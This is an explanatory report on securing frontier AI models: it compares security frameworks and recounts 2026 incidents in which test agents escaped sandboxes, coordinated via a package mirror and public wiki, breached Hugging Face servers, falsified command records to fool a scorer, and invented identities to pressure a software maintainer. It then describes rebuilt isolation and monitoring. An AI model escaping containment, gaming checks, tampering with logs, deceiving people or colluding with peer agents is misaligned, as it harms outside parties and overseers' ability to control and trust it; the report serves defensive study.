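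NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, has its own versions of these baselines. FedRAMP High is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle information classified as Secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, it includes FedRAMP High and adds rules for national security systems and classified information, and later layers override earlier ones. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on Impact Level 6.

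The draft's requirements for secure rooms draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The draft replaces government security clearances with the company's own vetting, and the official who would approve the room with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list both changes as open questions. They doubt that private vetting is enough against a major state, and ask whether a company's certification of its own rooms provides meaningful assurance.

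### Corporate certificates

Companies that sell software usually show customers an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them and sets up a process for reviewing both. An accredited body then audits the process and issues a certificate.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on one date, and for a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

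Neither framework specifies how strong an attacker a company must be able to stop, so a company could meet both and still be unable to stop a state or a skilled insider. The company also decides which systems the audit covers, so a certificate for the service that customers use may not apply to the research cluster where a model is trained. Customers may learn more from the scope statement, which lists the systems covered, than from the certificate.

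### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, with separate ones planned for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST describes them as a starting point that no organisation has to use. In January 2026 it issued an outline of the predictive AI overlay, with examples of software that forecasts when machines will need maintenance and software that screens job applicants.

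The outline by NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate-impact baseline. That baseline is reasonable for software that screens job applicants, but low for a model that governments would try to steal. It doesn't include SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, so the overlay has to add it. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would revisit it.

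NIST builds the overlays by matching controls to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Such a taxonomy would not include attacks by the model on the cluster, which also limits what the overlays can cover. The resulting text treats the model as the target. The outline's version of SC-7(10) is meant to stop an attacker from extracting information about the model, and its monitoring control is meant to detect attempts to corrupt or probe the model.

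The overlays for agents could fill this gap, but NIST does not expect to finish the series until 2027. On October 20, 2026, the only draft overlay text on its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy in November that covers AI agents, but it too focuses on attacks against them. If the agent overlays follow the same method, NIST will need another source for attacks by agents.

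### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | What it grades | Assumed adversary | Can the contained thing be the adversary? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Laboratories, by the microbe and the work | None; the main concern is accidents | No, a microbe has no aims | The institution; federal inspectors for the most dangerous microbes |
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | Protection of weights | Five classes, from amateurs to major states | No, only people and organisations | Nobody |
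| Anthropic's ASLs | Safeguards, by what a model can do | At ASL-3, people seeking weapons and mainly non-state thieves | Not at ASL-3; Anthropic handles sabotage by models separately | Anthropic; its trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| Draft SL5 standard | Systems around the most valuable models | Major states and insiders | Yes, but specific measures come later | The company |
| SP 800-53 | Systems, by the impact of a breach | Hostile attackers, spies, careless staff | Malicious code can be, but the catalogue does not address a model with its own aims | The organisation's assessors |
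| FedRAMP High | Cloud services for sensitive unclassified data | As SP 800-53 | As SP 800-53 | Independent assessors and federal agencies |
| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services for Secret data | Foreign states and insiders | As SP 800-53 | The Defense Department |
| ICD 705 | Secure rooms | Spies, intruders and eavesdroppers | No | An intelligence agency's accrediting official |
| ISO 27001 | Management of security; pass or fail | Whatever the organisation identifies | Only if the organisation says so | An accredited certification body |
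| SOC 2 | A service company's controls; no levels | None fixed | Only if the company says so | An independent accountant |
| NIST's AI overlays | Changes to the moderate baseline | People who corrupt, fool or probe a model | Not in the January 2026 outline | Nobody |

The frameworks with the strictest outside checks, FedRAMP High, Impact Level 6 and ICD 705, all predate models that could act as insiders. The draft SL5 standard is the only one in the table that names the model as a possible adversary, but companies check their own compliance with it. The European Code of Practice comes closest to combining outside checks with defenses against the model. It lists measures against self-exfiltration and is backed by a regulator, but it has no graded levels.

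### Six controls applied to a person, a script and a model

Suppose a training run fails overnight at the company from the earlier example. An engineer could look for the fault, a simple script could check for known problems and restart the run, or a capable model could investigate by itself. SP 800-53 applies to all three, but the controls that restrict the movement of data carry over best to the model, and those that rely on facts about human beings carry over worst.

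Information flow enforcement (AC-4) belongs to the first kind. It regulates where information may travel, regardless of who is allowed to see it. A rule against moving files from the training cluster to a public website blocks uploads by an engineer, a script or a model in the same way. AC-4 can also stop copies of a model from sharing information with each other, whereas engineers can always talk in person. A filter can check a permitted file's format and destination, but a model may be able to hide a message in an ordinary-looking log.

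Boundary protection (SC-7) requires the company to monitor traffic at the edge of its systems and at key points inside, and to connect to outside networks only through controlled gateways. Its extension, SC-7(10), adds regular tests of whether data can get out and covers both deliberate and accidental leaks. Both controls apply to a model without rewording.

AI agents push harder against a security boundary from the inside than scripts or engineers do. A script never looks for a way around a blocked connection, and most engineers would ask for permission. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent in a training cluster may exploit a small gap overnight, even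 if the same gap would go unexploited for years in an office network.

Least privilege (AC-6) limits users, and programs that act for them, to the access their tasks require. An engineer might be able to read the logs and restart a run but not open the weights. A script might need only a few commands, which its author knows in advance. NIST's outline explicitly applies the rule to AI agents and suggests giving each automated service a unique identity.

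It is hard to decide in advance what access the model needs, because it works out the steps as it goes. With too little access it can't find the fault, but if it runs with all of the engineer's permissions, its access is barely limited. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends short-lived identities with permissions for a single task. The logs would then also show which task each action belonged to.

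Monitoring (SI-4) applies to all three, but the warning signs differ. The script does the same thing every night, so any change suggests a fault or a break-in. For employees, SP 800-53 also calls for an insider threat programme (PM-12) that looks beyond computer activity, citing evidence that some insider crimes follow open resentment or conflict with colleagues. A model has no personnel file, and because it may solve the same problem differently each time, unusual activity is a weaker sign of trouble. The developer has the model's written reasoning, which no employer has for its staff, but SP 800-53 doesn't call for reading it or explain how far to trust it.

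Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) requires two authorised individuals to approve certain actions. If the engineer wants to change the code that guards the weights, a colleague has to agree, and the catalogue suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The script only waits for both people to approve. Having one model propose a change and a second model review it would follow the procedure but defeat its purpose. Two people notice different things, but Gekker and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and that one malicious input may fool both.

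Requiring human approval avoids that problem, but an agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day, and a tired reviewer will start approving requests without reading them. For operations on the weights, where human control matters most, the SL5 draft requires a member of the highest staff tier to take part in every dual approval.

Personnel screening (PS-3) has no equivalent for a model. The control requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access and again later. With a script, the company can read the code, test it and check a digital signature to confirm that it is unaltered. A signature on a model's weights also shows that the file is unaltered, but nobody can read billions of learned numbers as they would read a program. The company can test the model's behaviour, though evaluation awareness (the model recognising that it is being tested) makes the results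 less reliable. The rescreening schedule also fits badly, because Thiergart and colleagues set it at every 13 to 18 months, while a model in training may change every day.

### The July 2026 agenda

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published a ranked list of the subjects in AI security that most needed work. The team came mainly from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. One of the highest-ranked subjects was AI systems that attack the computers hosting them.

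The researchers first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society then attended a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each subject. The final list had 68 projects.

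To calculate importance, the researchers converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and took the average. They then used this formula:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term accounts for work already under way. If three groups are already studying a subject, a fourth should expect to contribute about a quarter of the progress.

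Attacks by AI on its own host ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.65, behind a public library of security resources, specifications for expert attack testing, plans for responding to incidents, and a risk management framework for AI agents. The topic ranks sixth in the appendix's raw scores, because a project on auditing AI companies scored higher but is missing from the published top ten.

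The exact rank means little because a rating of 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The average importance of 29.13 is possible only if eight people rated the subject and gave it two 5s, three 4s and three 3s. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the average would have dropped to about 18 and the cost-effectiveness score to about 0.40, and the subject would have ranked behind at least the next three on the list. The result is better evidence that several experienced people consider the subject neglected than that it deserves fifth place.

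Irregular also has a disclosed conflict of interest, because it sells attack testing and security assessments and the agenda recommends more of both. RAND told its independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them to check whether it had influenced the method or the recommendations. The topic of AI attacking its host is less closely tied to those services than the specifications for expert testing, which came second.

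The agenda mainly considers attacks in which someone directs the model, such as a dishonest employee or an outsider who plants instructions in the model's input. It says that most of the work would also help against a model that attacked on its own. It argues that an AI agent combines the hardest features of two familiar threats: an insider's broad access and the scale of an outside attack. Attacks at that scale would overwhelm security methods that depend on people investigating individual cases.

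They propose four projects:

1. A catalogue of the ways an AI agent could attack its host, showing what it can do that a person cannot and the reverse. An agent can run thousands of attempts in parallel without tiring, but it can't plug in a USB stick or follow someone through a door.
2. Separate threat models for different attackers and organisations, since a government agency and an AI company face different risks.
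3. Controlled exercises in which security teams practise against hostile agents and find out which controls work.
4. Standard tests of how easily an agent can be turned against its host, and how often it attacks unprompted when a task is difficult.

The first project would help show how much of the SL5 draft applies when the model itself is the threat. Mantraps and windowless walls don't stop software that is already inside, unless it needs a person's help. The cap on outgoing data and the use of signed code inside the enclaves apply directly.

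### Are new controls needed?

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA offers some support for the view that existing frameworks would be enough if companies followed them. The guidance's first practice has ten recommendations on technical controls for AI agents, and nine of them refer to existing security publications. These nine include limiting access, routing network traffic through a monitored gateway and fixing known weaknesses. The exception is the recommendation to give agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task.

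A July 2026 incident also supports this view. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a shared package service, although SP 800-53 already called for organisations to control and monitor such connections. OpenAI had failed to apply that standard, so a new one for AI would not have helped. Existing controls also have trained auditors and years of use behind them, which is partly why Thiergart and colleagues wrote an overlay instead of a new standard. Gekker and colleagues likewise recommend adapting proven methods and developing new ones only where AI requires it.

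The argument for new controls is that enforcing existing ones more strictly would not fix the assumptions behind them. A company could apply dual authorisation and personnel screening perfectly and still learn nothing about whether its model is deceptive. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. To fill a gap in how organisations define incidents, the same guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA adds a "control incident", in which an AI agent is the source, taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits or oversight.

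A control incident can also be a security incident, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that made an unauthorised payment through an account it was allowed to use would cause a control incident without necessarily breaching any computer's security, and a security team that watches only for break-ins could miss it. The new definition also has a gap, because it excludes actions the model takes when an attacker has planted them in its instructions. In the first hours of an investigation, a developer may not know whether the model acted on its own or followed an attacker's instructions.

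Some proposals would keep an existing control but require much stronger evidence that it works, as Division A of the Orange Book did. SP 800-53 already requires organisations to prevent exfiltration, for example, and Gekker and colleagues want engineers to prove mathematically that an agent cannot send out more than a set amount of data. Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most software, but Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to reduce it. A proof covers only the property that someone has written down, so it could show that a model stays within the data limit but not that what it sends is true.

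Existing controls cover most of what a company needs to contain a model, provided it treats the model as a skilled and possibly hostile user. They don't cover how to decide whether to trust the model with access. For example, an auditor using SP 800-53 could fault a company for letting sandboxed code reach the internet through a package server, but would find no control that requires the company to check whether its model deceives it.

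## The sandbox failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a running copy of a model with its own task and tools. Models also acted outside the limits of a test in other incidents that year, at OpenAI and elsewhere, but the attack on Hugging Face did the most documented damage.

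### Two months of warnings

The failures began with tasks that no agent could complete. According to OpenAI, an agent in training on May 8 had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files, but its sandbox blocked internet access. To get the files, it attacked the package mirror, one of the few services it could reach. The attack failed but left a file on the mirror. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. The agents could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

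By May 26, agents had used the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On June 26, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the mirror, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They saw agents using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

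The agents used the mirror so heavily that it crashed on July 4. Responders found the break-in the next day, took the mirror offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the message board. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror less than two days after it came online.

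An OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark in a letter asking the company for a full list of such incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, intending them to work separately. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.

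OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a new message board on the rebuilt mirror. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

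Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work to see how they got the answer, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks with the answers they already had.

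The search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find details of the scorer or records of earlier attempts. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, agents made a Hugging Face server reveal internal data. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters.

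By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, but it was never merged. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

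The agents also stored stolen material in a customer's account on a file-storage service and took over a container that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no wider damage to either service.

### Eleven days to an alarm

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, had already stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

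At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring software detected unusual activity by agents inside the company's research systems. This was eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access and eight days after they first breached Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software, took control of a machine that hosted the mirror, and created an administrator account.

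A second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, also gained administrator access that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the model used stolen keys left behind by earlier agents. Stopping those agents would not have prevented this, because the keys still worked.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

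### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI's 37-page technical report and the 91-page outside report appeared on the same day in August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The outside researchers focused on events from July 7 to July 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings and the slow alarm.

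The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, but the two reports disagree about what they were looking for. OpenAI says they wanted solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to understand the scorer, because many had already concluded their tasks were impossible. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the researchers classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. They did not check these classifications closely, and many agents had both motives.

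A disagreement about the logs matters more for security. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false command records in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. In one case, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another because the agent had secretly run something else. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, but neither report describes one.

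The false records that the outside researchers found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, because three people could not read them all in six days. They warned that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and might have misled them. Their message counts are therefore more dependable than their findings about the agents' goals or what the agents concealed.

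### Incidents that came to light later

After July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in some, agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. By contrast, OpenAI had said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data.

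In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had used a public German wiki as another message board. Agents using 3,700 names had posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They shared test answers and discussed ways around the sandbox. The wiki's administrator was already deleting pages by June 19, before the attack on Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment.

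Less is known about an escape at Anthropic. According to gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Preview Breaks Sandbox, Emails Researcher in Test* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview left its sandbox during an internal test, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. The article is AI-generated and relies on a social media post, so it is weak evidence for the details.

### The UK institute's 19 unauthorised actions

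The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different kind of failure in its own work. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

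Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

The agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

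AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, up to three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. No agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The sandbox worked as designed, but it left the agents free to act against anyone on the internet.

Some of the instructions were faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it had not specifically told the agent to avoid manipulating people or using the open internet in this way. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that OpenAI told reporters its model's two actions did break the test's instructions. The wording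 may therefore have differed between runs. Anthropic confirmed that its agent was behind the fake identities.

### September 20

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes in August, but another model reached the internet on September 20. The agent was working on an information-search task and did not have permission to go online. It found that a basic network service was still available and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. In its report, which Kahn quotes, OpenAI blamed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

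This time, monitoring raised an alarm much faster, within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown system then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models afterwards.

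The known effects were far smaller than in July, but two and a half hours would have been long enough for serious damage, given that the July agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend, on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

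### The incidents compared

The table lists the June break-in at the package mirror separately from the July attack because OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents between the two.

| Incident | Boundary that failed | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to stop | Effects outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package mirror, from June 26 | Access rights on a shared service | OpenAI's monitoring | The next day | Eight days after the first alarm | None in OpenAI's account of this break-in |
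| Hugging Face, from July 8 | Network limits, by way of the rebuilt mirror | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | Eleven and a half days at OpenAI | Hugging Face cut access on July 13; OpenAI began stopping tests five and a half hours after its alarm | Code on 41 servers; theft of credentials, private code and data |
| German wiki, by June | Limits on posting to the internet | The wiki's administrator, then outside researchers | Unclear | Unclear; posts continued for six weeks | 18,000 messages on a public site |
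| AISI's tests, July 25 to 28 | None; the test allowed internet access | AISI's monitoring | Up to three days | Within an hour of the alarm | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code; no known harm |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Network filtering | OpenAI's monitoring | About 15 minutes | About two and a half hours after the alarm | Questions to a public chatbot |

A faster alarm does not always lead to a faster stop. OpenAI's monitoring caught the June break-in within about a day, but staff let the test continue. In September the alarm took minutes, but faulty equipment delayed the stop. AISI's alarm was slower, but it stopped its agents sooner because its staff treated the first sign of an attack on outsiders as a reason to end every run.

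### Forbidden means to an assigned end

The best evidence of the agents' motives is their written reasoning, most of which suggests they were trying to complete or cheat on their tasks. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the test server. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

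A few agents held back. One refused to join because the attack was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

The agents also helped one another without being asked. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help others cheat. One agent urged another to sacrifice its attempt because the information would save "hundreds". So besides using forbidden means to pursue their assigned task, the agents had adopted a new, closely related aim.

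OpenAI thinks its training encouraged both habits. It had trained models to collaborate through an official tool, and some also learned to collaborate through improvised channels. Training had also rewarded agents for breaking out of their limits when a task did not work as intended. For example, one agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no such setting. The agent took administrator control of the system to change the time, and was rewarded. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

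After the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products. In early experiments, attacks on outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This suggests the agents had a learned habit that clear instructions can suppress, rather than a fixed wish to escape. However, a model that behaved well only when it thought someone was watching might produce the same result.

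Persistence also makes escapes more likely. One OpenAI model broke through its sandbox to enter the programming contest, whereas earlier models had given up on that part of the task, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to work.

### Concealment and resistance to control

There is good evidence that agents tried to deceive automated checks. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. These agents discussed the plan openly in their reasoning and said its purpose was to fool the scorer. Agents also frequently looked for ways around automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

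Agents deceived people outside the laboratories too. In July, one made a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The fake identities in AISI's test were a more elaborate deception, aimed at a particular person. AISI could not tell how far that agent believed it was in a fictional exercise, so it is unclear how much the episode shows about the agent's willingness to harm real people.

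Evidence that agents tried to deceive their developers' staff is much weaker. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, faint signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid being detected by humans. That is somewhat reassuring, but the false command records, whatever their purpose, could have misled a person as easily as a scorer.

The evidence is weakest for resistance to control. On the German wiki, agents discussed how to preserve information in case someone shut individual agents down, and one created a backup page named to survive the administrator's alphabetical deletions. This shows that agents tried to keep their shared notes, but not that they tried to prevent their own shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked access in July, some of the remaining agents took it for a fault and waited. The failed shutdown in September would count as resistance only if the model had caused it, but a faulty control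 could also explain it.

### Why motive does not change what the boundary must do

Hugging Face would have had to replace the same credentials and rebuild trust in its servers whether the agents wanted to harm it or to pass a test. It also had to respond before anyone knew what the agents wanted. Wijk and colleagues spent six days inside OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing to study the agents' motives, and were still uncertain about them.

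Knowing the source of the activity did not make it safe either. In June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the suspicious traffic to a hacking test and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test were inside another company's servers.

A model with no aim beyond finishing its task may still search every part of its sandbox for a way out, especially if the task is impossible, so the boundary has to withstand that search. A model that also aimed to hide its conduct could falsify the records staff use to detect an escape. Against such a model, the boundary has to hold even if no one notices the attack.

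## How containment was rebuilt from August 2026

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package mirror, a service they could reach from inside the sandbox. No test can rule out every unknown flaw, so from August OpenAI tried to build research systems where one flaw would not be enough for a model to reach the internet, and where staff could quickly stop a model that got through anyway.

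### Five layers of isolation

Suppose the model in the earlier example has written a program, and the company has to decide where to run it. Engineers can isolate the program in five main ways, and they often combine several.

| Layer | What separates the program | What it stops | What could still let the program out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives each running program its own memory | Reading or changing another program's memory | Files and connections open to the same user account |
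| Container | The operating system shows a group of programs its own files and network settings | Seeing other tasks on the machine | A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which all the containers share |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer runs its own operating system | Using a kernel flaw to reach other tasks | A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation |
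| Separate host | A physical computer runs no other task | Reaching other tasks through a shared hypervisor, memory or processor | The computer's network connection |
| Separate network | No route leads to other systems | Sending data or commands elsewhere, even from a captured computer | Any service that engineers connect to it |

Containers are popular because they start almost instantly and use little extra memory. But a program that exploits a kernel flaw can take over the whole machine, including every other container on it. If the same program ran inside a virtual machine, it would take over only that virtual machine and would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Giving each task a separate host costs more, because the host sits idle whenever its task is idle.

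A separate network offers the most protection once a model has taken control of its machine, because the model then has nowhere to send stolen data. But the separation also cuts the model off from software packages, web pages and anything else its task needs. Engineers usually connect a few shared services to provide these, and each service creates a way through the surrounding layers of containment. In July, agents got out through one such service, the package mirror, without breaching a container.

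Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking each of three independent barriers, its chance of breaking all three is 0.1%. But if all three allow traffic to the same package mirror, which has an internet connection, and the model has a 10% chance of taking over that mirror, its chance of getting out is at least 10%, however strong the barriers are.

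### The August rules

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. On August 18, it published the requirements this work had to meet.

The main network rule is that one compromised task or supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A company could meet this rule by disconnecting the package mirror from the internet. A separate system, which no model can contact, would download new packages, check them and copy them to the mirror. An agent that took control of the mirror could not then use it to reach the internet.

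OpenAI also required stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes and for ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a program that scores spreadsheets might have a flaw that a specially prepared spreadsheet can trigger. If that program ran outside the sandbox, the model could take control of it by submitting such a spreadsheet.

OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. In July, a second model had gained administrator access with keys that earlier agents left behind. Those keys would not have worked if they had expired at the end of each task. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model that drove the attack and said it was tightening access to weights more generally.

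The strictest requirements applied to Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to all other hacking-related work. On August 18, engineers still had to move many of Astra's training runs and tests to the new environments. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

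Stronger containment doesn't reduce the number of escape attempts. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI has therefore also changed its training. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes address two causes of the July attack, impossible tasks and agents that adopted one another's aims. However, a developer can't rely on the changes until it has evidence that the training worked, so it still needs to contain the model in the meantime.

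### Monitoring every token

Before July, OpenAI's monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking tests that led to the attack. The August rules required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, they required it for any use with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response:

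1. Activation probes, small detectors that examine the model's internal activity, run on every token it generates.
2. A second model reviews the cases that the probes flag.
3. An investigative agent takes a closer look at the cases that still seem suspicious.
4. An automated investigation examines the most serious ones before people respond.

The later layers check the model's commands, its available reasoning and the order of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The cheapest check runs first because having a large AI system read every word of another large system's work could cost about as much as the work itself.

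OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to generate the output being monitored. The percentage increase for a whole training run is smaller, because a run also uses computing power to adjust the model's weights.

False alarms are another reason several layers are necessary. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on one set of tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one agent in 1,000, a test with 50,000 agents would produce 50 false alarms. A security team that had to investigate all of them might start to dismiss alarms too quickly, as OpenAI's staff did with a real one in June.

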